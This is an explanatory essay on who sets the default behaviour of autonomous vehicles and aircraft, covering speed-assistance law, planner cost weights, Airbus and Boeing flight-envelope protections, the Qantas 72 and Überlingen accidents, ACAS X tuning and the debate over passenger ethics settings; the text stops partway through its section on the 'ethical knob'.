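# Who sets the default behaviour of autonomous vehicles and aircraft

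## What a default is and where it sits in the machine

Autonomous vehicles and aircraft use software to do some or all of the driving or flying. They include self-driving taxis, delivery drones, airliners with computerised flight controls, and even ordinary cars that brake by themselves. An owner or pilot can't decide every detail during a trip, so engineers settle most of the behaviour beforehand, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, how hard to brake, and how steeply an aircraft may bank. The default is what the machine does when nobody on the spot chooses otherwise.

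A driver assistance system steers and brakes a car, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task with no human watching the road, though often only on certain roads, at certain speeds or in certain weather. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives appointed by the federal transport minister, held that automation shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules and build the roads.

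### Defaults, settings and overrides

European law on speed warnings illustrates the difference between a default, a configurable setting and an override. Intelligent speed assistance works out the speed limit from road signs, maps or both and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes it compulsory in new motor vehicles and requires it to be running each time the driver starts the vehicle, which makes running the default. The driver must be able to switch it off, so it is also a configurable setting, meaning a behaviour that the user or operator can choose in advance, within a range the manufacturer offers. The driver must also be free to go faster than the speed the system prompts. This is an override, a person's power to overrule the machine at the moment it acts.

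Fixed logic means decision rules, limits or weights that the user cannot change. For example, Volvo decided in 2020 to cap its new cars at 180 km/h, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026). The cap applies whatever the road signs show, and the driver cannot turn it off.

The position of a switch in the car affects how many people use it. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, inspected 2,384 cars that owners had brought in for service around Washington, DC. They looked only at functions that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so they recorded whatever the factory or a driver had last chosen. Lane departure systems, which warn or steer when a car drifts out of its lane, were on in 87% of the cars, and were on more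 often when the control was in a settings menu than when it was a button. Audible speed warnings were on in only 14% of the cars that had them.

Inertia is hard to separate from approval in these numbers. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), a summary from the insurers' research institute that ran the study, Cox credited designs that are harder to turn off and less annoying. Still, a designer who moves a switch from the dashboard into a menu probably changes what many cars do, even though drivers can still choose.

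### Choosing beforehand and choosing in the moment

A setting and an override can both put a human in charge, but they require different kinds of decision. The difference is greatest when harm is unavoidable, meaning that every action the machine could take will, or probably will, hurt someone. The Ethics Commission imagined a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver who chooses between going over the cliff and steering towards the children decides in the moment whether to risk his own death. A programmer has to decide in general terms, for somebody else, without seeing the road. The Commission argued that even if the programmer's decision is right, it "remains an external decision".

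Criminal law also treats the two differently. The Commission noted that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. A court decides this afterwards, based on the particular circumstances. The Commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgements into instructions written in advance.

Overrides also pose problems. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) observed that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch, the "big red button", that returns control to the driver. They asked whether a car should hand over control when its software predicts a crash. The car's sensors cover all directions and probably work better in the dark than human eyes. The driver is better at interpreting a scene, but may have been reading a moment earlier and may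 not understand the situation in time. Gerdes and Thornton left the question open, and noted that designers of commercial aircraft had given final authority to the human in some systems and to the machine in others.

A configurable setting falls somewhere between the two. It can reflect the user's own values, but a passenger who selects "protect me first" months before an emergency knows no more about the conditions on the road that day than the programmer did. The same limit applies to the "ethical knob", a proposed dial between the passenger's safety and the pedestrian's. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019) describes it among other ways to program ethical behaviour.

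### Four forms of built-in choice

A default is easiest to read when it is a written rule. Gerdes and Thornton drafted three for cars, in order of priority. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break the first rule. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that would break either of the first two. Software can follow these rules by sorting objects into classes, without estimating who would suffer which injury. This makes the rules somewhat crude, because they protect a pedestrian from a bruise even if that means wrecking a lorry. Gerdes and Thornton conceded that the result might sometimes be worse for society. Loke adds that nobody can write a rule for every situation and that a car may misjudge which rule applies.

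A hard limit is a boundary that the software may not cross, whatever the gain. On airliners, envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude and load. In a car, the planner, which is the software that picks the path, rejects every path that breaks a limit before it compares the rest. Engineers call such a limit a constraint, and they often code written rules as constraints.

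Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that meets an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When they programmed the car never to cross either lane boundary, it stopped and stayed there, blocking the traffic behind it. They then let the car cross a boundary, but with a penalty for doing so. When they set a low penalty for crossing the centre line, as in a passing zone, the car passed the obstacle on the left when no traffic was coming. When the oncoming lane was too dangerous, it could use the shoulder.

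In this mathematics, unavoidable harm is a problem with no feasible solution, meaning that no combination of steering and braking satisfies all the limits at once. The more limits engineers add, the more likely this becomes. They could make every limit a very large penalty from the outset, but penalties of very different sizes can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. The common remedy is a soft constraint, which works as a limit while any permitted path exists and becomes a very large penalty when none does. Even a car built on absolute prohibitions therefore compares penalties when no path satisfies every limit.

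Those numbers are the third form. A cost function is the formula by which a planner scores possible actions, choosing the one with the lowest total, and a weight is the number that says how much one item counts against the others. Gerdes and Thornton give a harmless example for steering:

$$J = C_1 \sum_i e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_j |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here $e$ is the distance between the car's predicted path and the desired one at each point in time, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. A large $C_2$ makes the steering gentle but lets the car wander a little from its line, while a small $C_2$ holds the car to the line with abrupt movements. The paper calls such weights "tuning knobs", and neither of these two raises an obvious moral question.

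Planners can penalise danger in the same way. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that adds up penalties for risk, mobility and comfort. The risk penalty is a weighted sum of four principles for distributing risk, one of which gives less consideration to road users who are responsible for the risk.

The fourth form is behaviour learned from data. Engineers train a neural network, a program with many adjustable internal numbers, until its output scores well on examples or in simulation. As Loke points out, the rules the network ends up following exist only in those numbers, where nobody can simply read them. People still choose the examples and the scoring. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares an "ethical" and a "selfish" mode in driving software that learns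 by trial and error. The ethical mode's cost function counts the risk to everyone in traffic, while the selfish mode's counts only the risk to the car itself.

### One weight, two outcomes

A single weight can determine what a car does in an emergency. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, and the car can either brake in its lane or swerve towards a wall. The planner has an estimate of each person's chance of serious injury. It multiplies the passenger's chance by a weight $w$ and adds the pedestrian's.

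| Action | Pedestrian | Passenger | Cost | Cost at $w=1$ | Cost at $w=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.02 | $0.30 + 0.02w$ | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Swerve | 0.05 | 0.20 | $0.05 + 0.20w$ | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If the two people count equally ($w=1$), the car swerves and the passenger bears most of the danger. If the passenger counts double, the car brakes and the pedestrian bears most of it. The choice switches when $0.25 = 0.18w$, or $w \approx 1.39$. The weight therefore determines who is put in more danger, even though no line of code specifies this. An engineer might raise $w$ from 1.3 to 1.5 because test passengers felt exposed at junctions, without considering that the change shifts the danger to this pedestrian.

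Other ways of choosing would resolve the same emergency without using $w$. A hard limit at the lane boundary would make the car brake. Gerdes and Thornton's first rule, which puts pedestrians and cyclists above everything else, would favor swerving.

The estimates matter as much as the weight. Suppose the team that models injuries revises the pedestrian's risk under braking from 0.30 to 0.20. At $w=1$ the weighted total is now 0.22 for braking and 0.25 for swerving, so the car brakes. Correcting a statistic has moved the danger from one person to another. Gerdes and Thornton doubted that such fine calculations were worth much, given the uncertainty in a car's sensor readings of what is in front of it.

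### Values that nobody meant to build in

Loke quotes a test under which an algorithm contains a value judgement if designers who differ only in their values would have a rational reason to design it differently. His example is software that looks for disease in medical images. A designer who is especially worried about missing a diagnosis will accept more false alarms, and some patients will then have unnecessary operations. Choosing the weight $w$ also involves a value judgement by this test, because someone who thinks a car should give its passenger special protection has a reason to set it above 1, and someone who thinks the opposite has a reason to set it below 1.

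A designer can also build in a preference they don't hold. Gerdes and Thornton repeat a case from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and is programmed to hit the one wearing a helmet, since that rider is more likely to survive. The designer wanted only to reduce deaths, but the rule penalises riders for wearing helmets.

The point of view from which a planner calculates risk can have a similar effect. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) says that most planners that minimise risk use the car's own view or assume that a danger is equal for both parties. That assumption is often false. The car's next move may be certain from its own view but uncertain to a driver who has it in a blind spot, and a cyclist risks far worse injury in a collision than the person in the car.

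The researchers ran one planner through 683 simulated traffic scenes with three versions of the risk cost: the car's own risk, the risk to others, and the average of the two. In one left turn at a T-junction, the car that counted only its own risk pulled out before another vehicle arrived, while the other two versions waited. Across the scenes, switching from the car's own risk to the average raised the car's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut that of other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The other vehicles did not react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets. Still, an engineer who counts only the car's own risk because it is the simplest to compute shifts risk onto other people, even without meaning to favour the passengers.

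### Who could be doing the choosing

Six parties can have a hand in a default, and they control different parts of it.

| Who | What they control |
| --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Rules, limits, weights and training data; which settings exist and how far they reach |
| Owner | Settings chosen before someone else takes the controls |
| Passenger, driver or pilot | Settings for the trip, and the override if the design includes one |
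| Fleet operator | Where and when the machines run, and any settings for the whole fleet |
| Standards committee | Shared definitions, test methods and measures of acceptable risk |
| State | Which functions a machine must have, which defaults it must start with, and which powers its user must keep |

Several parties can influence how one car handles speed. The European Union requires a speed assistant. The manufacturer chooses how it reacts, which according to *Rzeczpospolita* can be a warning by sound or vibration, a stiffer accelerator pedal, or a function that regulates the speed. With Ford's MyKey or Volvo's Care Key, an owner can assign a lower top speed to a particular key before lending the car. The driver can press through a resisting pedal, or switch the assistant off until the next start.

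A fleet's defaults could depend on its purpose. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort and an automated ambulance might stay farther from pedestrians.

Having a power listed in the table does not by itself give anyone the right to use it. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an essay by the philosopher Jason Millar, separates the question of how a car should react in an unavoidable crash from that of who should decide, and names users, designers and policymakers as candidates. Millar argues that the skill to build a car gives its designers no authority to impose their moral decisions on everyone who rides in it. He concedes that asking who should decide can look odd at first, because programming the car seems to be the designers' job.

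## How airliners divided the last word between pilot and software, from 1988

Aircraft makers had to settle whether people or software had the final say long before car makers did. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. The pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Since every command passes through software, Airbus could program limits that hold no matter how hard the pilot pulls the stick.

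### What the A320's sidestick commands

On older aircraft, pulling the control column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by a matching amount. Pulling the A320's sidestick instead commands a load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. In steady level flight the load factor is 1 g. Pulling back commands more than 1 g, and the nose rises. When the pilot lets go, the command returns to 1 g and the aircraft roughly keeps its path. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll.

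Airbus calls this mode normal law. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists five protections in it: load factor, pitch, bank, angle of attack and high speed. The load and pitch figures below come from *A320 Protections*, a 2015 post by AF330 on a pilots' forum.

| Protection | Limit on the A320 in normal law |
| --- | --- |
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps and slats in; +2 g to 0 g with them out |
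| Pitch | 30° nose up (25° with full flap, and less at low speed); 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67° |
| Angle of attack | A maximum slightly below the stall |
| High speed | The nose rises if the aircraft goes too fast |

The bank limit matches the load limit. In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$, the load factor is $n = 1/\cos\phi$, or about 2.5 g at 67°. If the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67° and no further. If the pilot lets go, it rolls back to 33°.

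Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. A larger angle gives more lift until the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls. When an A320's angle of attack passes a set threshold, the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor. Pulling the stick fully back then produces the largest angle the software permits. Another function, alpha floor, sets the engines to full thrust.

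These protections depend on working sensors and computers. Normal law survives a single failure, according to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, documentation from FlyByWire Simulations, a group that models the aircraft for flight simulators. After certain double or triple failures, the aircraft drops to alternate law. According to the same documentation, in the most reduced form of alternate law the stick still commands a load factor in pitch, but it moves the roll surfaces directly and there is no bank limit. Further failures lead to direct law, where the stick's position sets the position of the surfaces, much as on an older aircraft. If all electrical power fails, the crew still has the trim wheel and the rudder pedals. Pilots regain full authority when several systems have failed at once, which may be when they are busiest.

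### Boeing's softer limits

The 777, in service since 1995, is also fly-by-wire, but Boeing gave it what Aviation Today (1999) calls "soft" limits. As the aircraft nears a limit, the crew gets warnings and the controls become heavier. Past about 35° of bank, for instance, the control wheel resists strongly, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. In the terms used for cars, the 777's bank limit is a default with an override, while the A320's is fixed logic.

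Airbus defends hard limits mainly as a way to prevent accidents. Airbus (2023) explains that the bank limit keeps the aircraft from rolling upside down and that the load limit protects the structure. Hard limits also let a pilot react without holding back, for example in windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. An A320 pilot can apply full thrust and pull the stick all the way back to get the best climb the wing can safely give, while a 777 pilot has to judge how hard to pull.

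Boeing's philosophy is that the software should inform the pilot of a limit without preventing a deliberate decision to exceed it. An emergency may be one that no designer foresaw, and the airframe has strength in reserve. As Aviation Today points out, the A320's 2.5 g limit applies even though engineers add a 50% safety factor, so the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. That reserve could matter to a crew pulling out of a dive above a hillside. At the bottom of the arc the radius of the flight path is

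$$r = \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}$$

so at the same speed $v$, going from 2.5 g to 3.75 g tightens the curve by about 45%. The crew might bend the airframe and survive. At low speed the override gains nothing, because the wing stalls before it can produce that much lift.

Some pilots think people exaggerate the contrast. In a letter printed in Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013), an airline pilot wrote that every jet has systems that warn or resist the pilot near the edge of safe flight. The pilot added that Airbus has slightly more of these systems, set to act slightly earlier, and that both makers' aircraft throttle back automatically if they fly too fast. In the forum thread *B777 FBW flight envelope protection*, alf5071h (2004) argued that designers had restricted pilots' inputs to protect the structure since long before fly-by-wire.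 Both have a point about the history, and Boeing later gave the 737 MAX an automatic nose-down function, MCAS. But the difference between resisting a pilot and stopping one matters when the limit itself is wrong.

### Qantas 72: a protection acts on false data

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with protections like the A320's, was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units that supply the flight computers with air data began to output false values in short spikes. Two minutes later, the computers responded to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the nose down, although the aircraft was not about to stall.

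FlightGlobal reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

Airbus had programmed the computers to filter out bad data. If one angle-of-attack reading suddenly jumped away from the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A second spike could get through if it was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post, quotes the investigators as calling the method "generally very effective". The investigators knew of no other case in which this weakness had led to a pitch-down command in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

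Defenders of hard limits can fairly weigh that record against the stalls the protection prevented, although nobody can count those exactly. The accident also shows an advantage of fixed logic, since Airbus could redesign the algorithm once for every operator. However, the crew of flight 72 could not overpower the protection. False data could still do harm under Boeing's approach, but that approach is designed to let pilots overpower a protection that acts on such data.

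### How TCAS gets two crews to do opposite things

Envelope protection concerns one aircraft and its crew, but the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has to get two crews who may never speak to each other to make opposite manoeuvres within seconds. The US Congress made TCAS compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry it.

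*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the unit works. The unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If another aircraft could become a threat, the crew hears "Traffic, Traffic". If the crew has to act, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about vertical speed, such as to climb or descend. To choose a direction, the unit models a standard climb and a standard descent, each with five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks whichever leaves more space between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest rate that gives enough separation.

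If both aircraft have TCAS, the unit that issues an alert also sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. Occasionally both units select the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft with the higher identification number must then reverse its advisory, regardless of who is at fault, how many people are on board or which aircraft climbs better.

All that the units coordinate is the advice, however, and the pilots still have to fly it.

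### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend less than a minute before the collision. Seconds after they began descending, their TCAS issued a climb advisory, and at about the same time the 757's issued a descend advisory.

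The 757's crew descended. In the Tupolev's cockpit, someone pointed out that the system was indicating a climb, but someone else replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew received an advisory to descend faster 22 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's crew received one to climb faster eight seconds before it. The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, killing all 71 people on board.

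The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) named two immediate causes, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported. The controller did not notice the danger in time, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. Aviation Safety Network's summary also gives the deeper causes the investigators found. For years the air navigation company had tolerated having only one controller at work on quiet nights. The rules on TCAS from regulators, manufacturers and operators were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", and did not clearly forbid the crew's fatal choice to keep descending.

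Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that one crew was not complying and had reversed the other crew's advisory to a climb. European analysts had identified this weakness in early 2000, and it had shown up in an incident over Japan in January 2001. TCAS version 7.1 later corrected it.

The BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, require pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots can still physically override the advisory.

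### Why each crew cannot choose for itself

The rule would be justified even if the machine's decisions were no better than a controller's. Suppose aircraft A and B are flying head-on towards each other at the same altitude.

| | B climbs | B descends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A climbs** | Still on a collision course | The paths separate |
| **A descends** | The paths separate | Still on a collision course |

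When two aircraft risk colliding, each crew needs to do the opposite of what the other does, so a sensible reason for descending doesn't help if the other crew has one too. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models such encounters as games because two pilots with different views of the situation can interfere with each other even when both mean well.

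Even if crews only occasionally overrode their advisories, the danger would be considerable. Suppose one crew in ten, acting on its own judgement, flies the opposite of its advisory. The chance that exactly one of two crews does so is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so both aircraft would go the same way in nearly a fifth of encounters. The crew that complied would be in as much danger as the one that did not, as happened to the 757's pilots at Überlingen.

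Airbus and Boeing could handle bank-angle limits differently because an A320's limit works whether or not a nearby 777 has the same one. They had to agree, however, on which aircraft climbs when two are on a collision course. A default that works only when several machines share it has to come from a common rule, and an owner, airline or pilot who changes it alone makes it worse for everyone.

A crew may see a hazard that TCAS does not detect, such as a third aircraft or high ground. ICAO's exception for safety partly addresses this, but it leaves crews some discretion. Habit can also lead crews to break the rule. Swiss investigators reported in 2013 on a crew that followed its advisory only at first, then returned to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft passed within 50 ft vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

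*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the collision rate for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours, a tenfold improvement since 1970.

### ACAS X and the cost of a needless alert

The software's rules matter more if pilots must obey them, and by 2010 nobody could fully explain them. Kochenderfer (2010) wrote that the TCAS logic contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Kochenderfer was a researcher at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre that had helped to develop the system. A few changes for version 7.1 had taken nearly six years. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X.

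The designers of ACAS X do not write rules for each kind of encounter. They specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and what each outcome costs, and a computer works out the best action for every situation in advance. The situation has five parts: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory now in force, and the time until the aircraft come close horizontally. For each situation $s$ and action $a$ the computer calculates an expected total cost:

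$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost, and $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ follows. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that an ordinary desktop computer needed about ten minutes to produce a table of roughly 300 megabytes. Once a second in flight, the unit estimates which situations it may be in, looks up the costs of each action, weights them by probability and selects the action with the lowest weighted cost.

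The system's choices depend on the penalties and rewards assigned to different events. Flight Safety Foundation (2014) reported example values from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA. A near mid-air collision, meaning a pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, carries a penalty of 1, and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. When the danger is over, announcing this earns a reward of 0.0001.

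If nothing else counted, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it cut the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Doubling the penalty for an alert to 0.02 would raise that threshold to two percentage points. By setting the penalty, the designers choose how many needless alerts they would accept to avoid one near collision. In Castle's example, where the penalty is 0.01, they would accept a hundred.

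Penalising alerts is a matter of safety as well as convenience, because needless alerts are dangerous. Kochenderfer (2011) warned that too many of them can push an aircraft towards a third one and lead pilots to stop complying. TCAS works only if both crews obey it, yet more than 80% of its alerts occurred when aircraft were flying normally and at a safe distance.

The optimisation also produced behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the table sometimes delays the alert until it is clearer which will end up higher, because an early alert might have to be reversed. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

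### Who set the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning ACAS X over fifteen months. In the first round, ACAS X reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which ruled out further reversals. To make the alerts less disruptive, they raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the gap between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one advised.

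They tested each round on millions of simulated encounters and on replays of more than 100,000 real ones. The risk of a near collision with TCAS was 3.60% of the risk without any system, compared with 1.48% for the final ACAS X table. ACAS X also produced 68% fewer reversals than TCAS and 28% fewer disruptive alerts. The paper gives the fall in all alerts as 59% in its summary and 50% in its main text. Advisories to climb or descend faster became 6% more common, because ACAS X starts with the gentlest advice that seems safe.

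These results come from simulation, and they depend on what the designers chose to model. An earlier version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to optimise it did not include such approaches.

Lincoln Laboratory did the tuning for the FAA, while two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, worked on the common specification. The most revealing account of who chose the values is a master's thesis, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015). It describes a method in which experts compare pairs of designs and say which they prefer, and an algorithm infers the weights that best explain their answers, so the experts don't have to give numbers themselves.

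In a small trial, Lepird first set the weights by intuition, at 0.990 for avoiding near collisions and 0.010 for avoiding alerts. The weights inferred from an expert's comparisons of designs were 0.508 and 0.492, so Lepird's first guess was far from what the expert wanted. The nearly equal weights do not mean that the expert thought an alert was as bad as a near collision, because each weight applied to a score measured against its own target.

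For the full system, the team showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. Their preferences changed the weights on twelve measures of performance. One weight rose from 0.05 to 0.232, and another fell from 0.17 to 0.037. The public cannot tell what these two measures are, because Lepird printed the weights but left out the measures' names to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial".

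This process was broader than a single manufacturer's engineers choosing a weight, and it included the people who would have to obey the advisories. Lepird's list leaves out passengers, although they are most of the people at risk. Because the names were withheld, outsiders also can't check how the experts balanced safety against convenience.

### One protocol, two kinds of logic

Manufacturers have little to decide once the table is finished, because regulators can standardise and certify it, and each maker loads the same numbers into its units. RTCA and EUROCAE completed the standard in 2018, and ICAO added ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, to its international standards in 2022, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

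European regulators then left the choice of system to the airlines. *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), an opinion from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), rejected a request to make ACAS Xa compulsory on new aircraft. The agency said the improvement over TCAS 7.1 was not proven well enough to justify a requirement. The regulation that followed in 2025, published on EUR-Lex, lets aeroplanes above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1.

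It is unclear how many aircraft have switched from TCAS to ACAS Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness says ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but according to FAA slides, nobody had applied for certification under the agency's original standard for the system. A US bill introduced in February 2026 would direct the FAA to modernise collision avoidance and require newer equipment on selected aircraft, according to congress.wiki (2026).

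Airlines can choose between ACAS Xa and TCAS because both use the same coordination messages. A variant called ACAS Xo gives pilots a limited choice as well. A crew can select one aircraft, such as one approaching a parallel runway, and get alerts suited to that manoeuvre, while the standard logic covers all other traffic. EASA had not yet assessed Xo for European airspace when it issued its opinion. Neither choice lets a crew decide for itself whether to climb or descend when the other aircraft's advisory depends on which way the crew goes.

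## Should the passenger, the maker or the state choose? The argument of 2014 to 2022

Philosophers began publishing on crashes with self-driving cars in 2014, according to *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018). Aviation regulators made every crew follow the same rule when two aircraft converge, but an early proposal for self-driving cars would let each passenger decide whom the car protects. Three legal scholars later proposed a dial for making that choice. Opponents argued that such a dial would get more people killed, including some who used it.

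The proposal is a personal ethics setting, which would let the passenger or owner choose whose safety comes first when harm is unavoidable. Its main rival is a mandatory ethics setting, a single setting for such cases that the law would require in every vehicle. If a car has neither, the manufacturer chooses.

### The tunnel problem

In his Robohub essay on who should decide, Jason Millar imagined a passenger in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before the car enters a narrow tunnel, a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

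Millar thinks no answer is right for everyone, so a designer who picks one for every car is choosing arbitrarily. For the passenger, the choice is an end-of-life decision. In medicine, it is settled practice that patients make such decisions, including whether to have chemotherapy and whether doctors should try to restart their heart. A doctor who imposes a treatment without consent acts paternalistically, and Millar calls a car whose maker has fixed the answer "paternalism by design".

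A year later Millar put the argument in more general terms. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) summarises his view that a technology can be a moral proxy, meaning it carries out a moral choice for someone else. If the maker programs the car always to protect its passenger, the car is the maker's proxy, and it will kill a child to save a passenger who would rather die. Millar considered it paternalistic for the maker to decide without asking the passenger, even if both would make the same choice.

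An obvious weakness of the medical comparison is that a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, while a passenger who tells the car to drive on kills a child. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that nobody can presume a pedestrian's consent to die so that a passenger can live. Millar could reply that no decision-maker can get the child's consent, and that the passenger, unlike the maker, has a life at stake. That gives the passenger a better claim to decide than the maker, but not a better claim than the state, which can also take the child's interests into account.

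Millar also accepts a practical limit. A car that asked its owner about every possible crash would be impossible to design, and the delay would lead to deaths that automation might prevent. Doctors ask for explicit consent only when a decision is serious enough, and Millar wants car designers to use a similar test of proportion, but leaves developing it to future work. Fossa, an engineering ethicist in Milan, later complained that writing on autonomy in automated driving had been fairly general and focused on crash algorithms, which gave designers only limited help.

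Robohub invited its readers to vote on what they would do in the tunnel. Bracanović cites a poll reported by Millar in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. Such a result is better evidence of how people want the car to react than of who they think should decide. Someone can want the car to drive on and still think that each passenger should choose. If a maker followed the majority in that poll, more than a third of the participants would get a car set to do something they had not chosen.

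### Lin's objection

The philosopher Patrick Lin replied in 2014 that adjustable ethics settings were a "terrible idea". According to Nyholm, Lin argued that some people might choose settings based on racist ideologies or other unacceptable views. Even choices that seem kind can be discriminatory. Lin discussed a car that must hit either a young girl or a grandmother. Many people would spare the girl because she has her life ahead of her, but Lin pointed out that engineers' professional codes rule out choosing on that basis. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) likewise warns that choosing victims by age, race, gender, profession or disability can count as discrimination, which governments and engineering associations prohibit.

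Defenders of a personal setting can answer this objection by limiting the options. If passengers can only choose how much weight to give their own safety against that of everyone outside the car, they cannot use the setting to discriminate between pedestrians by race. The setting can still shift danger from people in cars to people on foot, but so can a weight that an engineer chooses.

It is harder to answer Lin's other point, that a maker chooses which settings to offer and so cannot pass all the responsibility to the customer. Contissa and colleagues accept this for unlawful settings. Citing Lin, they say that if the manufacturer designed the dial to allow an illegal choice, both it and the passenger are liable. For lawful settings, they would give the maker no more liability than it has for an ordinary car, which they expect would make autonomous vehicles easier to bring to market. The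 remaining disagreement is about settings that are lawful but selfish. Nyholm sees an advantage in giving users some choice over these, because it may make it easier to hold them responsible for what their cars do.

Lin's chapter *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) gives reasons to doubt that a maker could avoid these choices by building a car that brakes well enough. Some collisions are physically unavoidable, hard braking may itself be too dangerous, and bad weather or a misaligned sensor can leave the car with only bad options.

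### How the ethical knob works

Contissa and colleagues, legal scholars at the University of Bologna, describe a control with three positions. In the altruist position, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In the egoist position, it always does the reverse. In the impartial position, it counts every life equally and takes the action that kills the fewest people. If the numbers are equal, it needs another rule, such as favouring one side or choosing at random.

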